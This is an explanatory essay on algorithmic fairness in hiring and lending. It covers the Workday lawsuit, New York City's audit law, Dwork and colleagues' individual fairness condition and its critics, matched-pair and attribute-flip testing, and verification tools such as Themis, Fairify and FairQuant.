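The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software relies on real applicants. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and received no offers. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that in July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, subject to later review.

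On 10 November 2026, by which time more than 15,000 people had joined, Workday asked the court to undo that decision. It also opposed wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of those who joined. Workday also says the claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

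That comparison is weak evidence that the software had no effect. Most applications end in rejection or no reply anyway, and the applicants and jobs at the two sets of employers may have differed. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

A matched-pair test could answer the narrower question of whether an employer known to use one of the features treats equivalent applications differently when only the signal of age changes. If it does, investigators would still need the software's scores to tell whether the tool or a recruiter was responsible. If it does not, the tool could still disadvantage older applicants through something the investigators had made equal, such as a recent graduation date.

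### Selection rates and matched pairs

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for the kind of gap at issue in the Workday case, and to publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the group selected most often to get the "impact ratio." For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

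The two invented tools below show how this can differ from the result of a matched pair. Each tool assesses 100 white and 100 black applicants.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | Black applicants selected if only their names were changed to white ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Tool B | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 50 |

Tool A does not use names but gives higher scores for unbroken employment, which fewer of the black applicants have. The city's audit shows a gap, but matched pairs with the same work history show none. Tool B lowers the scores of applicants with black names, but the black applicants in this pool are better qualified, so the two effects cancel out in the audit and only matched pairs would reveal the penalty. An employer needs both measurements to find both problems.

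The New York law does not set a ratio that a tool must reach. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 each per day, but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. A Connecticut law took effect on 1 October 2026 and, according to Mills, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

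The EU's AI Act classes most recruitment software as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, but the equality directives already apply to employers who use the software. The Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, request a technical test of a high-risk system. They can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange one if the system's documents do not show whether equality law has been broken.

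## What does individual fairness require of an algorithm?

Unlike a selection-rate audit such as New York City's, which compares groups, individual fairness compares people. A matched pair does too, but individual fairness covers everyone an algorithm assesses instead of a few invented applicants. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues defined it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), with online advertising in mind. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that a tracking company sorted website visitors into 66 categories, which Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show them. Dwork's team wanted to let such a company pursue its own goals as long as it treated similar people similarly, and they expressed that limit as an inequality.

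### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues describe a classifier as a function M that takes a person x and returns M(x), the probability of each possible outcome for that person. A lender's classifier might give an applicant a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of rejection. The similarity metric d(x, y) states how far apart two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

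D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures how differently the classifier treats the two people. One option is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, this is the difference between their chances of approval. The inequality is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes.

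Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700 and no one else, and the metric counts each point of credit score as a distance of 0.01. Two applicants who score 699 and 701 are 0.02 apart, but their chances of approval are 0 and 1, so D is 1, fifty times the limit. The lender could comply by making the chance of approval rise steadily with the score, from 0 at 650 to 1 at 750.

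| Credit score | Approval chance with a fixed cutoff | Approval chance with a gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0% | 0% |
| 675 | 0% | 25% |
| 699 | 0% | 49% |
| 701 | 100% | 51% |
| 725 | 100% | 75% |
| 750 | 100% | 100% |

The applicants at 699 and 701 now have chances 0.02 apart. But the lender has to approve a quarter of the applicants at 675 and reject a quarter of those at 725. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, 24% of the time the one at 699 gets a loan and the one at 701 does not. The condition allows this because it compares probabilities, not results. A rule that doesn't use chance can meet the condition only if everyone it approves is at the maximum distance from everyone it rejects.

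### Finding the best fair rule

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including any that gives everybody the same chance. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker assign a loss to each outcome for each person, and then look for the fair classifier with the lowest average loss. The average loss and the limits on each pair are both weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It can still become very large, since 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs. The solution also covers only the people in the data, so the lender needs a way to extend it to new applicants.

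Suppose the lender expects to earn $60 if it approves the applicant with a score of 701 and to lose $40 if it approves the one with 699. Its most profitable fair rule approves them with probabilities of 100% and 98%, for an expected profit of $20.80. If it instead expects to earn $40 on the first applicant and lose $60 on the second, its most profitable fair rule approves them with probabilities of 2% and 0%, for an expected profit of 80 cents. The fairness condition limits the gap between the applicants' chances of approval, but the lender's expected gains and losses determine whether those chances are high or low.

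### Statistical parity and the distance between groups

Statistical parity requires equal outcome rates across groups. A lender, for example, must approve the same share of black and white applicants. Dwork and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a decision-maker can achieve it while treating individuals badly. In one of their examples, a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will seem to justify discrimination later. Dwork and colleagues had also heard of a milder version, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to find the best ones. Individual fairness forbids this milder practice if the metric places strong minority candidates close to the strong majority candidates whom the firm does interview.

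A rule can satisfy statistical parity without satisfying individual fairness, and vice versa. Suppose half of group A have a credit score of 660 and half have 700, while half of group B have 690 and half have 730. A cutoff of 700 approves 50% of each group, which satisfies statistical parity. But it approves applicants from group A with 700 and rejects applicants from group B with 690, even though the distance between them is only 0.10. The gradual rule gives these applicants similar chances of approval (50% and 40%), but it approves 30% of group A overall and 60% of group B.

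No individually fair rule could produce a larger gap between these groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, provided that d never exceeds 1 and that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct distance. If we picture each group as a pile of earth spread along the scale of credit scores, the earthmover distance is the average distance the earth must travel, moved as efficiently as possible, to turn one pile into the other. Here all of group A's pile has to move up 30 points, or 0.30. Each member of group A has a counterpart in group B who is 0.30 away, and individual fairness limits the difference in their chances to that amount.

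If two groups have the same distribution of scores, the earthmover distance between them is 0 and individual fairness guarantees statistical parity. If the distance is large, individual fairness offers the weaker group little protection. Dwork's team gave the example of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, with 90% of its members in a low-credit category that contains equally many people from the majority. An advertiser who dislikes the minority could show everyone in that category a hostile message. The message would reach 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, yet the practice would be individually fair because people with similar credit see the same thing. The law might treat this as indirect discrimination.

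For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest enforcing statistical parity and keeping the Lipschitz condition only within each group. The algorithm matches minority members with majority members, keeping the distances between them as short as possible, and gives each minority member the treatment their matches receive. The alternative is to change the metric.

### Who decides which people are similar?

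Dwork and colleagues called access to a suitable metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They want the metric to be public and open to continual revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They note that many institutions already use something like a metric, such as a lender's credit scores or a college's formula for combining grades and test results. If these were public, applicants could at least challenge them. But Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) warn in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that credit scores may reflect past discrimination.

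A good metric may need to account for group membership. Dwork's team gave the example of a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose less talented ones go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for talent among finance students will pick the less talented members of the minority.

Whoever defines the metric also has to decide how much each difference matters. If a regulator halved every distance in the lending example, the chance of approval could rise by only half a percentage point for each point of credit score, so the gradual rule would have to span 200 points instead of 100.

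### Learning the metric from human judgments

No panel of experts can state a distance for every pair in a large population, so researchers have tried to infer the metric from a limited number of answers. Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) builds an approximate metric from the judgments of a human arbiter. The arbiter mostly says which of two people is more like a third, but must also give some distances as numbers.

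Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, don't need the numbers and allow the arbiter to make mistakes. They assume that the arbiter is more likely to err when the two distances are similar. For example, the arbiter picks the nearer person 88% of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 3, but only 55% of the time if they are 1 and 1.2. The algorithm searches for the metric that makes the recorded answers most likely. In tests, classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated metric were almost equally fair under the true one.

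However, a computer generated the answers in those tests from a metric the researchers had chosen. The tests also used about half of all possible questions, or roughly 840,000 answers for a set of 120 people. They show that the algorithm can recover a metric if one exists and the arbiter's errors follow the assumed pattern, but not that real people's judgments fit a single metric or that anyone could collect enough of them.

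Kim and colleagues need far fewer answers because they accept a weaker guarantee. Experts estimate the distances for a random sample of pairs, and the algorithm must satisfy the condition on average within many large, overlapping sets of pairs, such as those defined by a short list of characteristics. If the people paired in one set are 0.01 apart on average, and the algorithm may exceed the limit by another 0.01, then in at least 80% of those pairs the two people must receive predictions within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. People in the other 20% of pairs could receive very different predictions, so an individual with a complaint could not rely on the guarantee.

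Two recent studies asked people about similarity in criminal justice. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, used records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Ten people judged which defendants were similar without seeing the defendants' race. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.51 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Another 60 people then judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. Typical limits were about 0.04 among black respondents and 0.06 among white respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Limits varied much more within each group. By one measure, the middle half of the black respondents had limits ranging from 0.02 to 0.10. A regulator who adopted the median limit would impose a standard that many people consider too strict or too lax.

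Shah also found an easy way to meet the standard without changing any decisions. Shrinking every score towards 0.5 until the gaps between scores were a tenth of their original size cut the violation rate from 22% to zero. Everyone stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff, and the scores became less informative. A regulator should therefore apply the condition to the final decisions, where two people on either side of a cutoff still have chances of 0 and 1.

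*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examined which traits the metric should include. Its 234 participants saw pairs of real defendants with similar criminal histories, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk, and judged whether the difference in labels was fair. They called it fair 54% of the time when they saw only the criminal histories, 56% when they also saw race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. None of these differences was statistically significant.

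Nguyen's team concluded that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. The ratings do not support that distinction, and the case for including age rests on participants' written reasons and legal arguments. The 54% figure is a bigger problem for individual fairness. Either most of these defendants were not as similar as the researchers thought, or many people do not mind when similar defendants receive opposite labels. Nguyen and colleagues note that no US statute or regulation has yet implemented the criterion.

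### Is similar treatment enough?

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) argues that even with a perfect similarity metric, treating similar people similarly would not be a definition of fairness. He imagines a college whose software rejects every applicant. The software treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who could have succeeded there can rightly complain. Defendants can also rightly complain if a court's software raises all their risk scores by the same amount for no reason.

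One reply is that these decisions are wrong in some other way, perhaps unjust, but not unfair. Fleisher thinks that a rejected applicant would be right to call the decision unfair. He adds that if the reply were correct, individual fairness would matter less, since it would permit plainly wrong decisions. This second point is hard to answer because it does not depend on what "fair" means. Dwork's team could say that a college loses money by rejecting everyone, so the linear program would not recommend it. But this protects applicants only when the decision-maker's interests match theirs. For example, the lender who expected to earn $40 and lose $60 did best by rejecting almost everyone.

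The condition may also forbid fair rules. Fleisher cites work by B. Johnson and Jordan, who object that treating like cases alike would rule out sharp age limits, such as a minimum driving age. Someone a day too young is barely different from someone who has just reached the limit. If such limits are fair, similar treatment is not necessary for fairness, unless the metric counts the birthday itself as a large difference.

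Requiring similar treatment can also hurt people who want different things. Yona and colleagues (2019) show in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that it can give members of a protected group outcomes they like less. For example, if two equally qualified people want different jobs and there are enough of both, the employer cannot give each person the job they want, because a distance of 0 between them means they must have the same chance of each job. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that a decision-maker can manipulate individual fairness in some settings, although researchers had proposed it partly to prevent the manipulation of group criteria.

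Fleisher compares two colleges whose software takes race into account. One favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other treats a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Someone could write a metric for each college under which its software is individually fair. Fleisher argues that people must therefore decide what fairness requires before they can call one metric acceptable and the other not.

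Defenders can reply that a metric still puts those moral judgments in one place, and auditors can check thousands of decisions against them. Fleisher finds this reply promising, as long as a coherent metric exists. The reply also fits the original proposal for a public metric that people can dispute. The argument shows that the condition cannot settle moral disagreements, but auditors can still use it to catch decision-makers who depart from an agreed standard.

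A metric learned from human judgments can also reproduce a prejudice that most of the arbiters share, because averaging many answers cancels random errors but not shared ones. Fleisher therefore recommends checking group statistics too, which can reveal a bias that is hard to see in any single pair.

Fleisher also doubts that a coherent metric exists for every task. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. Fleisher reasons that Bridget must be as far from the ideal applicant as Claire was before the retake, and as far as Claire is now. But the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal, and no set of distances can satisfy all three conditions.

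This shows that a metric cannot reproduce the committee's judgments exactly. The problem is less serious for a rough metric, which could place all three applications close together without ranking them. The condition would then require only that they have similar chances. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a loose ranking, but notes that this would leave Claire tied with Bridget before and after the retake and would constrain how people are treated less. He concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several, and that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness.

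### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Many computer scientists treat individual and group fairness as conflicting and look for compromises between them. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that both can express the same principles of consistency (treating like cases alike) and egalitarianism (people should not suffer for circumstances beyond their control).

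Binns gives the example of a college that believes discrimination lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. The college could require statistical parity if it thinks discrimination explains the whole difference between the groups. It could also build the same belief into the metric by treating an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. If the college believes instead that the difference comes from free choices, it has little reason to do either. On this view, the underlying dispute is about what caused the difference between the groups.

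In the lending example, if a regulator decided that discrimination had lowered every credit score in group A by 30 points, it could add those points back before measuring distances. Both groups would then have half their members at 690 and half at 730. The earthmover distance would fall to 0, so every individually fair rule would approve the two groups at the same rate.

This is a good answer to the claim that the two ideas conflict in principle, but in practice the conflict becomes one over which metric to choose. People who disagree about why the credit scores differ will disagree about the 30-point adjustment, and as long as the metric separates the groups, a lender may have to give up accuracy to achieve both kinds of fairness. An average adjustment is also crude, because it gives the same 30 points to someone in group A who suffered no disadvantage as to someone who lost 60 points to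 it.

Binns makes the related argument that an individually fair algorithm still generalises, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, based on what happened to similar people in the past. This matters because people sometimes favour individual fairness in the hope that each person will be judged on their own circumstances. An applicant whose credit score fell because of a hospital bill may need a human reviewer who can consider facts the algorithm never received.

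## Is a matched-pair test a test of individual fairness?

A matched-pair test can usually show that a decision-maker violates individual fairness, but passing the test does not show that a decision-maker satisfies it. We can write each applicant as (x, a), where a is the protected attribute and x is everything else the decision-maker knows, such as education and experience. A matched pair is two applicants, (x, 0) and (x, 1), with the same x but from different groups.

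### What a gap proves

Suppose the similarity metric ignores a. The two members of a matched pair are then at distance 0, so the Lipschitz condition allows no difference between their chances:

D(M(x, 0), M(x, 1)) ≤ d((x, 0), (x, 1)) = 0

An employer who would invite (x, 0) 35% of the time and (x, 1) 27% of the time breaks this condition. In a test spread over many employers, the expected net gap is the average difference between the two applicants' chances across all pairs. If every employer satisfied the condition, each difference would be 0, and so would the average. A net gap too large to be luck therefore means at least one employer violated individual fairness, though it doesn't identify which.

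In a real correspondence test the two CVs are not identical, so call them x and y. Half the time the majority applicant has x and the minority applicant has y, and half the time it is the other way round. If p(x, a) is the chance of an invitation, the expected gap is

½[p(x, 0) − p(y, 1)] + ½[p(y, 0) − p(x, 1)] = ½[p(x, 0) − p(x, 1)] + ½[p(y, 0) − p(y, 1)]

The right-hand side compares each CV only with itself. Random assignment therefore gives the same average as sending every CV twice under different names, as long as one CV's chance does not depend on which other CV arrives with it. Changing the name must also not change anything relevant under the metric.

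### Pairs that the test never compares

With 1,000 different profiles and two groups, there are 2,000 possible applicants, who form 1,999,000 pairs. Only 1,000 of these pairs are matched, but individual fairness limits the difference in treatment within all of them, including the 999,000 in which both people belong to the same group.

The lender with a fixed cutoff at a credit score of 700 can pass a matched-pair test and still violate individual fairness. It approves applicants with 701 and rejects those with 699, whatever their race, so every matched pair gets equal treatment but similar applicants within each group do not. A manager who invites only graduates of his old college, whatever their race, also violates individual fairness if the metric treats other colleges as equally good.

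Matched pairs are few, but equal treatment within them extends the Lipschitz condition from one group to all applicants. Suppose every matched pair gets identical chances and the condition holds among white applicants. A black applicant with profile y then has the same chances as a white applicant with profile y, whose chances are within d(x, y) of those of a white applicant with profile x. The condition therefore holds between the groups, and by the same argument it holds among black applicants.

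When the metric ignores a, individual fairness therefore has two requirements. People with the same profile must receive the same treatment whatever their group, and people within any one group must be treated similarly to the degree that they are similar. A matched-pair test examines only the first, which is also closer to the legal ban on direct discrimination.

| | Matched-pair test | Individual fairness |
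|---|---|---|
| Pairs covered | A sample of pairs with equivalent profiles from different groups | Every pair, including two people from one group |
| Similarity | The investigator matches the profiles | A metric gives a distance for each pair |
| What is observed | Decisions, often only one per applicant | Each person's chances, which an auditor must know or estimate |
| What a pass means | The test detected no group difference for the profiles sampled | No two people's chances differ by more than the distance between them |

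### Leaving the protected attribute out

With software, an investigator can make a perfect matched pair by an attribute flip, which means changing only the protected attribute in the input and running the system again. A model that never receives the attribute passes every flip, because its input is the same for (x, 0) and (x, 1).

Dwork and colleagues call this approach "fairness through blindness" and reject it because other data can encode the missing attribute. They cite a study that inferred whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting this information from his own profile would not have hidden it. An older example is redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or not white.

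*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a selection system at St George's Hospital Medical School that learned from past decisions by human screeners. The screeners had rejected applications with mistakes in English, which non-native speakers made more often. The system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and it kept doing so after the applicants' English had improved. A test that changed only a field for race would have missed any bias that came through birthplace and address.

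Whether using a postcode is unfair depends on the metric. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from one postcode and 40% of applicants with the same income and debts from another. If the metric includes only income and debts, the distance between these applicants is 0, so the 0.30 difference in approval rates violates individual fairness. But a regulator might accept that the postcode is relevant, perhaps because it affects the value of the home that secures the loan. If the regulator sets the distance at 0.35, the lender complies. The attribute flip gives the same result under both metrics because it never changes the postcode.

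An auditor could also flip the postcode, but would first have to suspect that it matters. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, propose a more systematic check. A bank would ask the regulator to allow certain inputs, such as salary, even though they correlate with sex. The regulator would then check whether the remaining inputs reveal anything about an applicant's sex beyond what the allowed ones do. It would have to examine inputs in combination, because owning a pet, for instance, might be equally common among men and women, yet help to reveal someone's sex if it goes with a high salary only among men.

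The regulator would also have to check how the bank calculates each input. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank replaces the last digit of every salary with 0 for men and 1 for women. An auditor who flips the field for sex but leaves the salary unchanged would see no effect, although the bank could base every decision on sex. Chockler and Halpern concede that a bank with better machine learning than the regulator might use correlations that the regulator cannot find.

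### When opposite violations cancel out

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 1,000 matched pairs, each with one white and one black applicant. The lender approves only the white applicant in 50 pairs and only the black applicant in another 50. The net gap is zero, so McNemar's test gives no evidence that the lender prefers either race.

That would be a reasonable conclusion if people made the decisions. Unbiased loan officers who approved 5% of applicants, independently and at random, would approve one applicant and reject the other in about 95 of 1,000 pairs. The auditor sees only one decision on each application and can't find out what the officer would have done on another day, because sending the same application again would arouse suspicion and the officer might remember the first decision.

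A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so each applicant's chance of approval is either 0 or 1, and a single run shows which. If such a model produced the same result and the metric ignores race, each of the 100 split pairs would violate individual fairness. Unlike the gross measure in housing tests, this count would include no pairs split by chance.

Some software makes decisions partly at random, and a classifier often has to do so to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If such a model approves one application in a pair and rejects the other, that single result proves no more than it would with a loan officer, but the auditor can run each application many times. If the model approves one version of an application in 350 of 1,000 independent runs and the flipped version in 250, the difference is nearly five standard errors. That establishes a violation for one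 profile, which a test of human decision-makers can almost never do.

A zero net gap means that neither group loses approvals overall among the profiles tested. But the deterministic model rejected 50 black and 50 white applicants, each of whom would have got the loan with a different entry for race. The violations may also follow a pattern that the average hides. For example, the model could favour white applicants under 40 and black applicants over 40. Auditors should therefore publish the number of split pairs in each direction as well as the net gap, and break both down by other characteristics.

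### When the same degree means different things

A metric does not have to ignore group membership. In the example from Dwork's team, different cultures steer the most talented minority students towards engineering and the most talented majority students towards finance. Suppose, to keep it simple, that every student follows this pattern and the metric measures only talent. An employer could use either of two rules:

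| Applicant | Talent | Rule A: invite finance students | Rule B: adjust for group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, finance | High | Invited | Invited |
| Majority, engineering | Low | Rejected | Rejected |
| Minority, finance | Low | Invited | Rejected |
| Minority, engineering | High | Rejected | Invited |

Under this metric, the matched-pair test gives the wrong result on individual fairness for both rules. Rule A passes every attribute flip because it ignores the applicant's group, but it violates individual fairness. It rejects the talented minority engineer and invites the equally talented majority finance student, although the two are at distance 0. Rule B satisfies individual fairness because it treats equally talented people equally, yet it fails every flip.

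*Mutatis Mutandis* has a similar example about tenure. A university that looks only at publications refuses tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 papers. It also refuses a man with 12 papers, so an ordinary matched pair shows no difference in treatment. If the metric treats her 12 papers as equivalent to a man's 18, to account for the time mothers lose to childcare, her comparator becomes a man with 18 papers, who did get tenure.

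The steering example is simpler than a real job market, where some talented members of the minority will study finance. Rule B rejects them because of what is typical of their group, and US employment regulations forbid that kind of generalisation. An employer who could measure talent directly would not need the rule. A prejudiced employer could also defend almost any gap by claiming that the same degree is worth less in one group. A metric that depends on group membership can be right, but its proposer should have to justify the adjustment with evidence. Without that evidence, a failed flip is a good reason to suspect unfairness.

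### Causal discrimination and Themis

Software engineers turned the attribute flip into an automatic test. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) define causal discrimination as the share of possible inputs for which changing only the chosen characteristics changes the output. They contrast this with the group score, the difference between groups' approval rates. The deterministic lender with 100 split pairs in 1,000 has a causal discrimination score of 10% and a group score of zero.

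Their tool, Themis, needs a program to test, a list of the valid values for each input, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. It works as follows:

1. Themis picks a value for every characteristic at random, such as age 42, female, married and employed.
2. It runs the program on this profile, then on versions that differ only in the protected attribute.
3. If any version gets a different output, Themis counts the profile as a case of discrimination and moves on to the next one.
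4. After a minimum number of profiles, it calculates the share p that failed and the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of profiles so far and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It stops once the margin is small enough.

If a tenth of profiles fail, Themis needs about 140 profiles to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, and about 3,500 to get within 1 point. It runs each input only once and stores the output, which makes sense for a deterministic program but not for one that may give different outputs for the same input.

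Themis can also search for combinations of characteristics that affect decisions. If changing race alone alters the decision for 75% of profiles, changing race or sex or both must do so for at least 75%, so Themis need not test that combination separately. In Galhotra and colleagues' experiments, such shortcuts cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by an average factor of 148.

They tested 20 models trained on American census records or German credit data, 12 of which used methods designed to prevent discrimination. One decision tree, built to avoid sex discrimination when predicting income, had a group score of only 0.52%, but changing the person's sex altered its prediction for 11.27% of profiles. If both estimates are accurate, about 5.9% of profiles changed in one direction and 5.4% in the other, so most of the changes cancelled out in the group score. Changing race altered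 the same tree's prediction for 38.4% of profiles, so a developer who corrects for one attribute should still test the others.

The estimates are imprecise. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score can never exceed the causal score, but in several of their results it does. For one model, the group score is 8.9% and the causal score is 7.2%, so at least one of the two must be off by at least 0.85 percentage points. An error of that size is too small to explain the difference between 0.52% and 11.27%.

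Some of the most striking Themis scores are easy to misread. One model scored 98.1% for country and race together. Themis counts a profile if any combination of country and race changes the output, and dozens of countries make for many combinations. The score therefore doesn't mean that a typical change of race or country would alter 98.1% of decisions.

Random profiles also include combinations of characteristics that few real people have, because Themis chooses each characteristic separately. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that characteristics such as age and education are correlated, and Themis can use a realistic set of profiles if the user supplies one. An auditor who wants to know how many applicants a bank treats differently because of sex should supply such a set. Random profiles are more useful for finding faults before anyone uses the software.

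Other researchers have since developed tools for other kinds of model. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, sets out a standard format for testing language models, in which the tester generates prompts, collects the responses and evaluates whether they are fair. A standard format makes tests easier to repeat, but any tool that works by trying examples can miss a violation. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) notes that DICE, a testing tool that uses information theory to measure individual discrimination, cannot guarantee that a model is free of it.

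### What zero failures can show

The formula for the margin of error is unreliable when Themis finds no failures. If p is 0, the margin is also 0, whether Themis has tried 100 profiles or 100,000. Themis would therefore stop as soon as it reached its minimum number of profiles and report a score of zero with apparent certainty.

A better calculation starts from the true share of profiles that would fail, v. If the tester draws n profiles independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − v)ⁿ. A violation rate is hard to reconcile with a clean result if this chance is below 5%. The largest rate that remains plausible therefore satisfies

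(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − v) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When v is small, ln(1 − v) is close to −v, so v is about 3/n. An auditor who finds no failures in n random pairs can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

| Random pairs with no failures | Violation rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if a test finds no difference in treatment in 1,000 matched pairs, a bank with 100,000 applicants could still be treating almost 300 of them differently because of their sex. But if the model is deterministic, one pair that receives different decisions proves that the model changes some decisions when only the protected attribute changes.

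The bound applies only to the population from which the auditor sampled profiles. If the auditor finds no violations in a thousand pairs based on random applicants to a bank in London, that does not limit the violation rate among applicants in Glasgow. Testing a thousand profiles with random values for every characteristic would not limit it either, since very few of them may resemble real applicants. The bound also fails if the auditor chose the profiles by hand or made many small variations on one CV, because those are not independent random draws. A model that rejects everyone will treat both profiles in every pair the same, so the auditor should also report how many applicants the model approved.

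Chockler and Halpern likewise recommend sampling real applicants. They proved that certifying a whole system is co-NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, too many to check one by one. Checking a single applicant is easy, because the law protects only a few attributes and most of them have few possible values. They argue that a regulator needs to consider only people who actually apply. That is sensible for supervising a bank, though it leaves a small risk that the system will treat a future, unusual applicant unfairly.

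### Proving that no violation exists

Formal verification tries to remove that risk by reasoning about all possible inputs at once. It is used either to prove that no violation exists or to find a counterexample, meaning two similar people whom the model treats differently. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) presents verifiers for linear and kernel classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks. These verifiers are sound but not complete, so their proofs of fairness are reliable, but they may fail to find a proof for a model that is fair.

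Most tools for checking neural networks examine whether small changes to one given input can alter the output. Fairness requires a different check because it concerns pairs of people anywhere in the range of possible inputs. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) solves this by joining two copies of the network side by side. The combined network takes two people as input and outputs 1 if the copies give them different outputs. An ordinary verifier can then search for any pair of similar people that produces a 1.

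Khedr and Shoukry call two people similar if each characteristic differs by no more than a set tolerance. When the tolerance is zero for everything except the protected attribute, their verifier checks every possible pair of people who differ only in that attribute. Larger tolerances for the other characteristics bring the test closer to individual fairness in the full sense.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, applied verification to 25 neural networks, most of them collected from a public website where data scientists share their work. The networks predicted income, credit risk or the response to a bank's marketing. Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify found at least one failed flip in 19 of them and was inconclusive for the other six. With an hour and a finer division of the inputs, it found failures in three of those six. It did not fully certify any network.

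That result sounds worse than it is, because one failure anywhere is enough to produce it. Fairify divided the possible inputs of one German credit network into 201 parts, proved that the applicant's sex made no difference in 199 of them and found failures in the other two. The failures can also involve very unusual people. One counterexample from an income model was a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and differed only in race. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* points out that tools like Fairify don't show developers which counterexamples are most important.

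*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates the share of inputs for which it can prove that changing a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't change the decision. Kim, Wang and Wang illustrate the method with a small hiring model that uses sex, an interview score from 1 to 5 and between 0 and 5 years of experience, which makes 30 male–female pairs. The first analysis of all 30 pairs is inconclusive. FairQuant then splits them by interview score and proves that both members of each pair get the same decision in the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5. After another split, it proves the same for the six pairs with a score of 3. It has then certified 60% of the pairs, and it continues until it has resolved the rest or run out of time.

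This figure is more informative than a simple verdict, but it is a share of possible inputs, not of real applicants. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a related approach, which bounds the probability that a randomly drawn similar person would get different treatment.

Readers of a fairness certificate should check how it defines "individual fairness". In FairQuant and Fairify's basic test, the phrase means only that changing the protected attribute alone doesn't change the model's decision. It has the same meaning in Zhang and Sun's *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), which starts with a network that provably ignores the protected attribute and trains it with updates that preserve this property, so the finished model doesn't need to be verified. But a developer can get the same guarantee by leaving the attribute out of the model's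 inputs, so a certificate of this kind gives no protection against a model that uses postcodes as a substitute for race.

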